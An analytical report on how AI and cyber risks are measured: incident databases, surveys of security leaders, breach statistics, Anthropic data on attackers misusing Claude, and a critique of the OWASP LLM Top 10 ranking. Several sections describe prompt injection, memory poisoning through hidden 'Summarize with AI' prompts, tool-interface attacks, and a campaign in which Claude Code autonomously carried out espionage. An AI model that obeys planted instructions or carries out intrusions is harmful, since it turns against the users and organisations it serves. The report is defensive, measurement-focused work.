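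Allmendinger and colleagues used the same classification, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, but found different proportions. Malicious use of all kinds made up 43% of their 9,001 incidents. All system failures and limitations, including unreliable AI, made up 13%, a smaller share than unreliable AI alone made up in RiskNet.

The difference may partly reflect where the news was published. About two thirds of the reports that Zhang and colleagues grouped into incidents came from a commercial collection of negative AI news from China. RiskNet also allows several labels for each incident, while the other study allowed only one. The model that labelled RiskNet was unreliable at this level of detail, scoring 0.58 in tests where 1 is perfect.

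The ranking also depends on how finely the categories are divided. Unreliable AI comes first in RiskNet's detailed list, but cyberattacks and fraud together account for about 30%, so someone who combined them could conclude that misuse was the bigger problem. Fraud's share varies less between sources, at 12% in RiskNet and 15% in the comparison by Rao and colleagues.

Filtering incidents from a single source can reverse the ranking of incident types. When Allmendinger and colleagues kept only the 1,901 incidents they could match to company filings, the share involving malicious use fell from 43% to 8%, while the share involving system failures and limitations rose from 13% to 30%. The company behind a misused AI system is often missing from the records, so those incidents can't be matched.

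### Missing denominators

A count of incidents cannot show how dangerous a technology is without a measure of how much people use it. Mengesha and colleagues use the example of Americans who sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025 about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

To estimate the real numbers, the researchers started from OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that rate to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot, then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot responded badly.

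| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

Judging by the database entries, the problem grew sixfold. According to the estimates, the number of bad responses grew by two thirds, while the chance of getting one fell by almost half. The total is needed to work out expected loss, while the rate helps show whether chatbots are becoming safer. Both estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and the researchers put only a 59% probability on their conclusion that harm per conversation was falling as use grew.

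Deliberate attacks are harder to estimate because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not classify the trend for either. Both are among the threats central to the dispute over novelty bias, and public data are not yet enough to show whether each attempt is becoming more or less dangerous.

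### Slow harms and severity

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from the three main incident collections. It warns that emotional dependence, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems rarely produce a single event that someone can report. Such harms would look rare in any collection of incidents, even if they affected many children.

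Counting incidents also hides differences in severity. In 2018 a robot at an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. In 2023 Snapchat's chatbot posted a meaningless image that some users mistook for a photo of their wall or ceiling. Allmendinger and colleagues classify both as unreliable AI, and each counts as one incident.

Some collections also record how severe incidents are. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that the OECD monitor does this, as does the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which adds severity labels to the AI Incident Database. These labels help readers compare past harms, but they don't help them judge a catastrophe of a kind that has never occurred.

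### Company filings as an alternative

Financial filings are an alternative to the news, and companies can face legal liability for misleading statements in them. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. But Allmendinger and colleagues found that for half of the 1,901 incidents, companies had not disclosed the type of risk involved, either beforehand or in their next filing.

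Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms such as disinformation, damage to the shared information environment and concentration of power. The researchers' explanation is that companies disclose harms that could cost them money. Filings therefore have their own bias towards risks to the company.

The filings are more useful as a measure of attention. Only one company disclosed cyberattacks and weapons as an AI risk at the end of 2022, but 45% did by the third quarter of 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases in which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk. Almost all of them came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and only 6% came within a year after an incident of the same type at that company.

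Companies thus seem to have responded more to a new technology than to their own experience. Novelty bias could explain this, but so could a sensible judgment that the technology had changed the risk.

### Judging the phase instead of counting

Public-health agencies have long had to act on incomplete data, and Abraham and colleagues propose borrowing their approach. Instead of calculating an exact level of risk, a panel of experts would judge which of six phases a type of incident has reached:

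1. **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded a case.
2. **Rare occurrence:** cases appear now and then.
3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated:** cases increase faster than use of the technology.
4. **Endemic and unmitigated:** cases remain common and controls have not reduced them much.
5. **Endemic and mitigated:** cases continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. **Rare and mitigated:** controls keep cases few and mild.

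The researchers first tried to identify the phases with statistical models alone. For self-driving cars, the phases based on the AI Incident Database matched those based on California's mandatory reports in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The researchers then read the underlying reports and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and the October 2023 accident after which Cruise left the market. This suggests that experts can find information in the reports that raw counts don't show. But this wasn't a blind test with an independent panel, so it doesn't establish how accurate such panels would be.

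The deepfake case shows how much classification depends on judgment. Under the formal rules, recent deepfake incidents counted as endemic and mitigated. Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" instead, because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. That may be right, but a panel could also make the same change just because it finds deepfakes especially alarming.

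A panel can correct for a burst of publicity or known growth in use, but it cannot calculate an incident rate without a denominator, such as total use. A threat's phase also does not show whether it deserves more money than another threat, because phase does not measure expected loss or the marginal value of spending.

The approach could even encourage familiarity bias. Abraham and colleagues stress that a lack of recorded cases is not evidence of safety, but they also suggest that threats in the first two phases may need only passive monitoring. An unprecedented catastrophe would stay in the first phase until it happened, so a government that followed this advice might prepare too late.

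### The same problems in security data

Breach statistics, such as Verizon's annual figures, have similar gaps. They count only confirmed cases of data reaching someone unauthorised, so they leave out failed attacks, undetected ones, and attacks that halt a business without exposing data.

Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. Altaba, formerly Yahoo, agreed in 2018 to pay $35 million over SEC charges that it had failed to disclose a massive breach. Requiring more disclosure does not necessarily make the data more informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that companies' cybersecurity warnings were associated with later breaches, but less so after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to issue warnings regardless of their exposure.

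Successful defences also make a threat look smaller than it is. Suppose an email filter stops 99% of the phishing messages sent to a company. The breach record will include only the damage done by the remaining 1%. If the security chief stops paying for the filter because the record shows so little damage, a hundred times as many messages will reach the staff.

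## What security leaders fear, compared with how breaches happen

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 87% of respondents said AI vulnerabilities had increased over the past year, which seems to confirm that AI dominates security leaders' fears. The survey ran from 25 August to 1 October 2025 and included 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries, among them 316 security chiefs and 105 chief executives. The Forum produced the report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services, and the partners of the Forum's cybersecurity centre include the security vendors Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks.

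### What the 87% measures

A World Economic Forum survey listed seven risks and asked whether each had increased, decreased or stayed the same. The Forum writes that 87% of respondents identified AI vulnerabilities as the "fastest-growing" risk, but the question did not ask which was growing fastest, and respondents could answer "increased" for all seven.

Answers about how a risk has changed also do not show how large people think it is. Suppose AI-related attacks on a company rise from one a year to three, while phishing attacks rise from 1,000 to 1,100. A well-informed security chief would say that both had increased, even though phishing remained far more common.

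Respondents also named the risks that most concerned them for their own organisation, which is a better guide to how large they think each risk is. Security chiefs ranked ransomware (attacks in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment) first, supply chain disruption second and the exploitation of software flaws third. AI vulnerabilities were not in their top three.

Chief executives ranked fraud and phishing as their top concern, followed by AI vulnerabilities and software flaws. A year earlier, their top three were ransomware, fraud and supply chain disruption. The shift in concern towards AI was therefore clearest among chief executives, who are further from the daily work of defence.

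The chief executives' answers also varied with how resilient they thought their organisation was to attack. Those who rated its resilience as high put AI vulnerabilities first and ransomware fifth. Those who rated it as insufficient put fraud first, ransomware second and AI vulnerabilities fourth. The Forum suggests that resilient organisations are more attuned to emerging risks. They may also have less to gain from further work on familiar threats, which would make turning to AI sensible. Or their leaders may be complacent about ransomware. The data don't show which explanation is right, and the published percentages are consistent with groups of only 27 and 16 people.

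### From attackers to data leaks

Respondents to the same survey chose the security issue related to generative AI that worried them most. The share choosing the growing capabilities of attackers, such as better phishing and deepfakes, fell from 47% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, while the share choosing leaks of personal data through AI tools rose from 22% to 34%. The change was sudden, since the 2024 answers were almost the same as those for 2025.

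Each year's answers add up to about 100%, so when one worry rises, others must fall. Security leaders may have worried about attackers as much as before and only become more concerned about leaks. Leaks through AI tools are also a new threat, so novelty may still have attracted attention. But an employee pasting a confidential file into a chatbot is much less dramatic than a criminal using AI. If drama determined what security leaders worried about, their answers should not have shifted toward leaks.

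There was good reason for the change. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users reached AI services through accounts their employer did not control. Software that monitors data leaving companies most often caught people submitting source code. These violations of company policy may have led to few breaches, but they gave security chiefs direct experience of the problem.

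The survey closed the month before Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, disclosed an espionage campaign in which Claude carried out much of the work. A survey a few months later might have found more concern about attackers.

### Other surveys of security leaders

AI ranks higher in some surveys. ISACA, a professional association that sells training and certificates, polled 2,963 people in security, IT audit and related fields about the year ahead. When asked what would keep them awake at night, 59% chose AI-driven threats and deepfakes, the most common answer. Failing to detect or respond to a breach came next at 36%, followed by insider threats and human error at 35%. From a list of threats, 63% chose AI-driven social engineering (using AI to manipulate people into handing over access or money) and 54% chose ransomware.

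These results fit the charge of novelty bias better than the security chiefs' ranking does, but AI-driven social engineering is partly an old threat under a new name. A respondent worried about phone fraud using a cloned voice could choose that option without thinking AI mattered more than fraud.

KPMG (2026), a consultancy that advises companies on security, found that phishing, ransomware and denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) were among the most common attacks that organisations had experienced. But security leaders most anticipated AI-powered attacks over the next two to three years. As with Splunk's 2024 survey, this difference may only mean that people expect the threat to change.

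In March 2026, the consultancy BCG (2026) and GLG, a firm that connects clients with experts, surveyed 302 security chiefs. Of these, 89% reported AI-enabled attacks on their organisation, and 35% reported attacks that had a significant operational or financial impact. If those answers are accurate, security chiefs' concern about AI is based partly on attacks they have already experienced. The answers are hard to check, though, because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

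Survey results that mention "AI" can also mislead readers about what people fear. Hospitality Net's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* describes a survey of more than 200 security chiefs in retail and hospitality. An industry body for sharing threat information produced the survey with the research firm IANS. AI was a primary concern for 71%, ahead of ransomware and phishing. The examples of risks they cited were data leakage, misuse by insiders and weak internal controls, and did not include autonomous hackers.

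### How breaches began

Verizon's report draws on almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate attacks. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. The main findings about how attackers first got in are based on about 20,000 of these, because they exclude breaches caused by employees' errors or misuse of their access.

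Attackers began 31% of these breaches by exploiting a software flaw, 16% by phishing and 13% with stolen credentials. Another 6% began with pretexting, in which the attacker deceives the victim in conversation with an invented story, often by phone. Stolen credentials had accounted for 22% a year earlier, but part of the fall occurred because Verizon began listing pretexting separately. Without that change, stolen credentials would have accounted for 16%.

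These percentages count only the first step of each breach. Attackers who enter through a software flaw often steal passwords afterwards and use them to get further in. When Verizon counted stolen credentials at any stage, they appeared in 39% of breaches. A security chief who judged the threat from stolen passwords by the 13% figure would seriously underestimate it.

Ransomware appeared in 48% of all breaches, up from 44%. The 48% figure may be too high, because Verizon had expanded its bulk collection of data on extortion campaigns and suspects that criminals invent some of the victims they publicise. But *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), from Rapid7, a security company that investigates attacks for its customers, gives a similar share, with ransomware in 42% of the company's investigations in 2025.

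The table compares the Forum's survey with the closest figures from Verizon. The categories overlap, since one breach can begin with a flaw in a supplier's software and end with a ransom demand.

| Risk in the Forum's survey | Respondents who said it had increased | Security chiefs' rank | Chief executives' rank | Closest figure from Verizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vulnerabilities | 87% | Below 3 | 2 | None |
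| Fraud and phishing | 77% | Below 3 | 1 | Phishing began 16% of breaches, as in the year before |
| Supply chain disruption | 65% | 2 | Below 3 | Third parties were involved in 48%, up from 30% |
| Exploitation of software flaws | 58% | 3 | 3 | Began 31%, up from 20% |
| Ransomware | 54% | 1 | Below 3 | Appeared in 48%, up from 44% |
| Insider threat | 32% | Below 3 | Below 3 | Insiders, including careless ones, were involved in 12%, down from 18% |
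| Denial of service | 28% | Below 3 | Below 3 | Rarely counts as a breach |

The security chiefs' top three concerns match the three largest figures in the last column, all of which were rising. Software flaws also replaced fraud and phishing in third place between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, while flaws were becoming a more common way for attackers to get in. That was more than seven months before Verizon published its results, so security chiefs seem to have noticed the change through their own work or other current information. This is much as one would expect from the experiments on learning from experience.

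The table is less useful for judging the chief executives, because much fraud exposes no data and so is never counted as a breach. It may be reasonable for them to put fraud first, since 73% of respondents in the Forum's survey said that they or someone in their network had been affected by online fraud within a year.

The comparison also cannot show whether leaders neglect stolen passwords, an example critics often cite, because the Forum's list of seven risks did not include them.

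### Whether AI explains the rise in exploited flaws

The increase in exploited flaws could instead support the argument that AI has already changed how breaches happen and leaders are right to fear it. Verizon encouraged this reading in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which says that 31% of breaches start with exploitation "in an AI world" and mentions that flaws detected by AI were in the news. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, then reported that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had overtaken stolen credentials in data breaches.

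Verizon's 31% includes every kind of software flaw, regardless of who or what discovered it, and does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. Verizon found an increase in a familiar threat, which CGTN wrongly reported as a new one.

Verizon's evidence about AI comes mainly from a separate dataset on people who misused Claude. Of the techniques for breaking into networks that they sought help with, 32% involved exploiting flaws. Verizon calls this concerning because exploitation was also rising in its breach data. This concern is an inference from two trends, since the people in one dataset are not linked to the breaches in the other.

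In the same data, phishing accounted for 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for breaking in, more than exploitation did, yet the share of breaches that began with phishing barely changed. Heavy use of AI for a technique therefore doesn't show that the technique is succeeding more often. AI could still have helped more with exploitation than with phishing, but the breach data don't show this.

Verizon's researchers think slow patching contributed more to the rise than AI did, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). They examined how organisations dealt with flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to have been exploited. Organisations fully patched 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to finish patching one rose from 32 days to 43.

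Most of the flaws under constant attack were also old. Verizon found signs of recent exploitation for 991 flaws in the CISA catalogue, and attackers tried to exploit nearly half of them almost every day. About 80% of that half were in the public register of flaws before 2024, so attackers did not need AI to discover them.

Defenders still have reason to pay attention to recent attacks. Verizon also followed about 1,000 flaws over six years, recording how long it had been since the last known attack and whether another came within 30 days. The chance of another attack fell by roughly half after 30 days without one, halved again by 90 days, and again by about nine months. After a year without attacks, a flaw was about as likely to be exploited as one that nobody had ever exploited.

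Giving priority to recently attacked flaws can therefore prevent more harm than treating all known flaws equally. This approach ranks flaws by the date of the last attack rather than by their age, so it is not novelty bias. A ten-year-old flaw that criminals exploited yesterday may deserve attention before one discovered last month that they have not exploited. Verizon warns that AI could weaken this pattern by making it easier for attackers to exploit many flaws at once.

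### How new AI-assisted attacks are

Verizon worked with Anthropic to find out whether attackers were using AI for unfamiliar methods. Anthropic had taken action against 793 users for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. It compared their requests to Claude with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the non-profit MITRE maintains. The median user had sought help with about 15 techniques.

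Verizon then counted how many known malicious programs and hacking tools used each technique. The median was 55, and under 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Most users were getting help with well-known tasks, such as disguising files or removing traces of an attack.

A technique can be uncommon without being new. This method could not have identified a completely new one, because every observation had to fit a category that MITRE had already defined. The sample also leaves out attackers who used other models or whom Anthropic failed to catch, and the most skilled may be among them.

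Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps attackers to automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. It argues that existing defences do not need replacing but must keep up with faster attacks. It adds that the assessment "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published", and acknowledges in its press release that the report's data predate the latest advances in leading AI models. The framework that Google described later in 2026 exploited known flaws, which fits Verizon's conclusion, but it did so without human input, which fits less well.

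*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a fuller account of the Anthropic data. Its three authors, who all work for the company, studied 832 banned accounts over a full year, choosing those with enough detail to classify. The table shows four of the most common uses and one rare use.

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or information | 65% |
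| Collecting data from a compromised system | 56% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 55% |
| Moving from one computer to others inside a network | 6.5% |

Most account holders used Claude to prepare attacks, and relatively few used it to operate inside a victim's network. The 54 who used it to move between computers had a higher average risk score (56.4) than all accounts (46.8).

The score runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of three parts: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Guru and colleagues chose not to multiply the parts because a zero in one would make the whole score zero, and they wanted to notice someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how much concern a case deserves rather than expected loss, which would require the probability that an attack succeeds.

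The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Users also asked for less help with building tools and more with finding accounts and extracting data, which attackers usually do after they have got in. Guru and colleagues think this reflects a real shift towards more dangerous uses, although they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

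Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 users in its version of the data had high or critical scores, so most of the increase was probably from low risk to medium. A rising share among banned accounts also doesn't measure how many more attacks took place or how many succeeded. Still, the direction of the change gives defenders a reason to pay more attention to AI than past breaches alone would justify.

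### An espionage campaign with an ordinary profile

The attacker with the highest score in the study, 100 out of 100, was GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the attacker behind a campaign it disclosed in November 2025. Verizon describes the campaign as the first documented case of state-sponsored espionage carried out largely by AI. The campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

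GTG-1002 connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to existing software for testing network security. This let Claude act as an agent, choosing and carrying out a series of steps without waiting for instructions at each one. It explored networks, exploited weaknesses, moved between computers and extracted data.

GTG-1002 did not stand out by the number of techniques it used. It used 30, more than the median of 16, but several low-risk users used more than 30. Across all the accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, which explains about 7% of the variation in scores.

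A frequency table records which techniques attackers used and how often. It leaves out who made the decisions, how quickly one step followed another, and whether the steps formed a complete attack. Two people could therefore have identical entries even if only one of them attacked anyone. The first might ask a chatbot about 30 techniques over several months. The second might build a system that uses the same 30 in sequence against real targets, choosing each step from the results of the last.

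Ranking techniques by frequency makes the problem worse. Moving between computers was the strongest marker of a high-risk user, but it made up only 0.7% of the observations, so it would come near the bottom of a list of common uses. ATT&CK also had no category for an AI that directs a whole attack, so it left out the most important feature of the campaign.

The same limitation applies to Verizon's finding that under 2.5% of observations involved uncommon techniques. That figure covers individual techniques, but GTG-1002 was new in how an AI combined familiar ones. A defender who took the 2.5% as proof that AI had changed little would risk familiarity bias.

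The campaign shows that a threat can be new in an important way even when almost all of its techniques are old. But a single case is weak evidence of how common such attacks will become. Anthropic's score is also not independent proof of how dangerous the campaign was, because the company designed the score after investigating the campaign.

### How far fears and breaches diverge

Security chiefs' fears differ only slightly from how breaches happen. The ranking they gave the Forum matches the main patterns in Verizon's data, and much of their concern about AI is about leaks and internal controls. The gap is wider for chief executives, who ranked AI vulnerabilities second, and for the broader group of professionals in ISACA's poll. Novelty bias may explain some of that gap, but both groups were at least partly thinking about the future, and breach data ending in October 2025 cannot show whether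 they were wrong about 2026.

A critic could reply that what people do matters more than what they say, and that organisations patched a smaller share of flaws than before. We would expect such a fall if fear of AI had drawn security teams away from routine work.

The amount of patching suggests otherwise. One dataset that Verizon used counts a catalogued flaw once for each system it affects, so a flaw on 1,000 computers counts 1,000 times. It recorded 296 million instances in 2024 and 527 million in 2025, from roughly the same number of organisations. After 28 days, 27% of instances were still open in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Organisations therefore closed about 216 million instances within four weeks in the first year and 343 million in the second, an increase of nearly 60%, but they fell behind because the total grew even faster. More staff or money might have helped them keep up, but these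 figures are not evidence that they had turned away from patching to chase AI threats.

Security chiefs who set their priorities by past breaches will be well prepared for ransomware but may be slow to prepare for attacks that an AI directs. A campaign like GTG-1002 might add only a few entries to a record of 22,000 breaches, however important its targets were.

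## An expert ranking of AI security risks scored against incidents

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose lists of security risks guide how companies test and protect software. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which maintains that list, reports that people downloaded the 2026 edition more than 10,000 times in 48 hours. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment alone, but for 2026 the project also compared that judgment with thousands of public records.

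Lambros and Wilson (2026) describe the comparison in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Wilson founded the list and Lambros co-leads it, so they were checking their own project's work, though they do not speak for OWASP in the paper.

### How Lambros and Wilson built the comparison

For the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), about 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks by importance, and the researchers converted the scores into a median rank for each risk. Ten candidates were already on the 2025 list, six were new, and four were narrower risks that the project planned to fold into existing entries. The 2026 edition credits "hundreds of AI security experts" with its development, but only this much smaller group voted.

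For the incident data, the researchers collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had a usable label. Three databases of software flaws (CVE, GHSA and OSV) supplied 6,297 of these, and AIAAIC, a hand-curated collection of AI controversies, supplied 342. Most of the labeled records are therefore not necessarily incidents in the usual sense, because a flaw database lists weaknesses that people have found and reported, whether or not an attacker has used them. The comparison reflects known flaws more than attacks or losses.

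Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) separately classified each record under one of the 20 risks or as out of scope. To measure classification errors, a reviewer labelled 1,200 records by hand, and the researchers checked another 323 classifications. They estimated precision, the share of records filed under a risk that belong there, and recall, the share of a risk's true records that the classifier finds. Precision was 93% for prompt injection but only 13% for weaknesses in the databases that language models search for relevant text.

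These error rates can be used to correct the classifier's counts. As an invented example, suppose the classifier assigns 100 records to a risk, with 60% precision and 30% recall. About 60 of those records belong there, and they make up 30% of the true total, so the true total is about 200. Lambros and Wilson used a Bayesian version of this calculation, which gives a range of plausible totals for each risk and therefore a range of ranks.

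The correction is much less reliable for the AIAAIC records. The researchers had not measured precision for any of them, or recall for 16 of the 20 risks. They assumed precision of around 50% and recall of about 1%. Dividing by 1% multiplies a count by 100, so a few news stories could greatly change a risk's estimated total.

### How far the two rankings agree

Lambros and Wilson measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in rank more than small ones. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

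The result was 0.20, meaning the two rankings disagreed 80% as much as chance would predict. The 90% interval runs from -0.16 to 0.57, so the rankings could be unrelated or agree moderately well. The interval is wide partly because the researchers could compare only 17 of the 20 risks.

Even a precisely estimated kappa of 0.20 would not prove the experts wrong, because they voted on importance, while cases in the records are counted regardless of severity.

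The table shows the five largest gaps, with 90% intervals for the incident ranks and the paper's uncertainty ranges for the experts' ranks.

| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Tool-interface exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponised abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

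Only prompt injection and misinformation have ranges that do not overlap. The other gaps could be much smaller than they look.

If voters favoured new risks, the six new candidates should have done well. Memory poisoning and tool-interface exploitation did, but weaponised abuse came 17th, and two others finished near the bottom of both rankings. This is a rough test, because a risk new to the list may already have been known, but it shows that voters did not favour every new candidate.

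### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker places text where an AI system will read it, so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. Novelty bias is unlikely to explain its top ranking, because it is the best-known attack on language models and has topped all three editions of the list. Voters may instead have stayed close to the previous year's ranking, a bias that Lambros and Wilson acknowledge.

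OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to effective defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the published list: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is possible, just as a good email filter can make phishing look rare. But the count would also be low if few people attempted serious attacks, and a high count would also have justified ranking prompt injection first. Distinguishing effective defences from a lack of serious attacks requires data on attempts.

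For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth colleague searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. They confirmed 12,075 on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one host in 87,000. Many were not attacks in the usual sense. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers, and thousands of other instructions were meant to protect a site's content or identify visiting bots. In tests, 13 models complied at most 8% of the time when they received plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the format preserved more of the page's structure.

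Models usually resisted and serious attempts on the web seemed rare, so both explanations have some support. The search looked for known phrases on web pages, so it would have missed unusual wording and attacks sent by email. The threat may also be growing. A daily.dev summary of a separate Google scan reports that the attacks were unsophisticated but that malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

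Wilson also told ReversingLabs, a security company, that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which fits poorly with the idea that defences are succeeding. Companies could still be preventing harm by limiting what a fooled model can access, as the 2026 list recommends.

The labels may also contribute to the gap. Prompt injection is a method, while some other entries are results. If an injected instruction makes a model reveal customer data, the record could count as either prompt injection or disclosure of sensitive information, but it gets only one label. Lambros and Wilson found that their classifier put too many records into a few crowded categories, including disclosure. Their correction should remove some of this error, but it doesn't determine which label is right when both apply.

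### Threats too new to have a record

Memory poisoning plants instructions or false information in what an AI assistant remembers between conversations. Tool-interface exploitation targets the connections a model uses to work with other software, especially those built on a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Lambros and Wilson argue that both threats are so new that public records do not yet fully reflect them.

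Independent evidence shows that memory poisoning already happens. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that 31 companies had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling a visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. It found more than 50 such prompts. The OECD's incident monitor lists the case (*Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, 2026), but Lambros and Wilson did not use that monitor. The low count may therefore reflect their choice of sources as well as the threat's newness. But biased product recommendations are a mild harm and don't by themselves justify ranking memory poisoning fourth.

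The explanation is less convincing for tool-interface exploitation, because flaws in the connecting software are the kind of problem that flaw databases collect. If the records are merely late, the count should rise quickly over the next few years.

These two threats are the best candidates for novelty bias in the comparison. Any new threat's high rank could be excused by saying it is too new to appear in incident records, even if it never does much damage. We can't tell from the 2026 data whether voters foresaw real harm or were drawn to what was new. A fairer test would compare the 2026 vote with incidents from 2027 and 2028.

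The enthusiasm had a limited effect on the published list. The project kept all six new candidates out of the top ten, although Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that the entry on prompt injection now covers instructions that persist in an assistant's memory.

### Misinformation and weaponised abuse

The experts gave low ranks to misinformation (false or misleading output) and weaponised abuse (using AI to harm others), although both appear often in the records. Both categories include political deepfakes, which are dramatic and fairly new. If drama or novelty had driven the vote, these risks should have ranked higher.

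A better explanation is that much of this harm lies outside the list's purpose, which is to cover weaknesses in applications built on language models. Making a fake video of a politician does not require exploiting such a weakness, so a voter could consider deepfakes a serious social problem and still rank them low here. But a security team that used only this list to set its priorities could overlook deepfakes.

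The published list gives a different reason to take misinformation seriously. Invicti quotes its warning that once people or other software act on what a model produces, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". The warning is sensible, but deepfake cases are not evidence for it, because they do not show how often a coding assistant damages a system by acting on its own mistake.

The counts are also questionable. Lambros and Wilson attribute the 863 records of weaponised abuse to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and disinformation. But only 342 labelled records came from AIAAIC, so at least 521 of the 863 must have come from databases of software flaws. Deepfakes should be rare there, so many of these records may be misfiled. Misinformation's second place is also uncertain, because it depends on AIAAIC records for which nobody measured precision, and because the reviewer found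 misinformation hard to separate from weaponised abuse.

### What the robustness check tests

Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking "robust" because better classifiers do not change it. To test this, they set a rule for choosing a winner, then had four language models relabel a set of records. The original classifier had a balanced accuracy (average accuracy with every category counted equally) of 0.863, while the others scored between 0.691 and 0.744. The original classifier's frequency ranking also had a correlation of 0.918 with the ranking based on the reviewer's labels.

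These results suggest that the incident ranking does not depend much on which of these classifiers produced it. They do not show whether the experts are right, because the test did not use the 29 voters' scores. Testing the experts' ranking would require a new vote with different practitioners, or a check of how well the ranking predicts later harm.

Even the narrower result has weaknesses. Three of the four challengers were the same models that had voted on the labels, and all four were well behind the leading models of 2026. The paper's descriptions of the original classifier also conflict. According to one, the models' consensus placed 2,394 records out of scope. According to another, the classifier never used the out-of-scope label and put every record in a risk category, including the roughly 38% of the hand-labelled set that belonged in none.

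A single reviewer, the project's author, assigned the hand labels. The reviewer first labelled each record without seeing the models' answers and disagreed with their consensus on about 900 of the 1,200 records (75%). After the reviewer saw the answers, disagreements fell to 553. Seeing the answers may have helped the reviewer catch real mistakes, but it may also have swayed the reviewer, which would make the "truth" in this test less independent. Lambros and Wilson call for a second reviewer and describe their findings as exploratory.

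### Why the vote counts for three quarters

For the 2026 list, the project put the vote and the incident rates on a common scale, then weighted the vote 75% and the incident data 25%. A risk one standard deviation below average in the vote must therefore be three above average in the data to get an average combined score. Misinformation ranked second in the incident data but rose only from ninth place in 2025 to seventh in 2026.

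The incident data did not affect the final ranks of three risks, because the researchers could not estimate how many incidents of each the classifier missed. One was unbounded consumption, in which an attacker or a faulty program runs up huge computing costs. It rose from tenth to sixth on the vote alone.

The project's leaders told ReversingLabs that the list is a consensus product, and that one noisy year of data should not override practitioners' judgment. OWASP's older list for web applications relies mostly on data. According to OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), data from tests of more than 2.8 million applications determine eight of the ten categories, and a survey fills the other two because the data reflect the past. Kapernikov, a technology company, puts the number of survey respondents at 221. That survey is more than seven times as large as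 the one for the AI list but has much less influence.

Better data partly justify the difference. The web tests show what share of applications has each weakness, but the language-model records lack the total number of applications needed to calculate a share. That missing total is a good reason to give the records little weight, but it does not make 29 opinions reliable.

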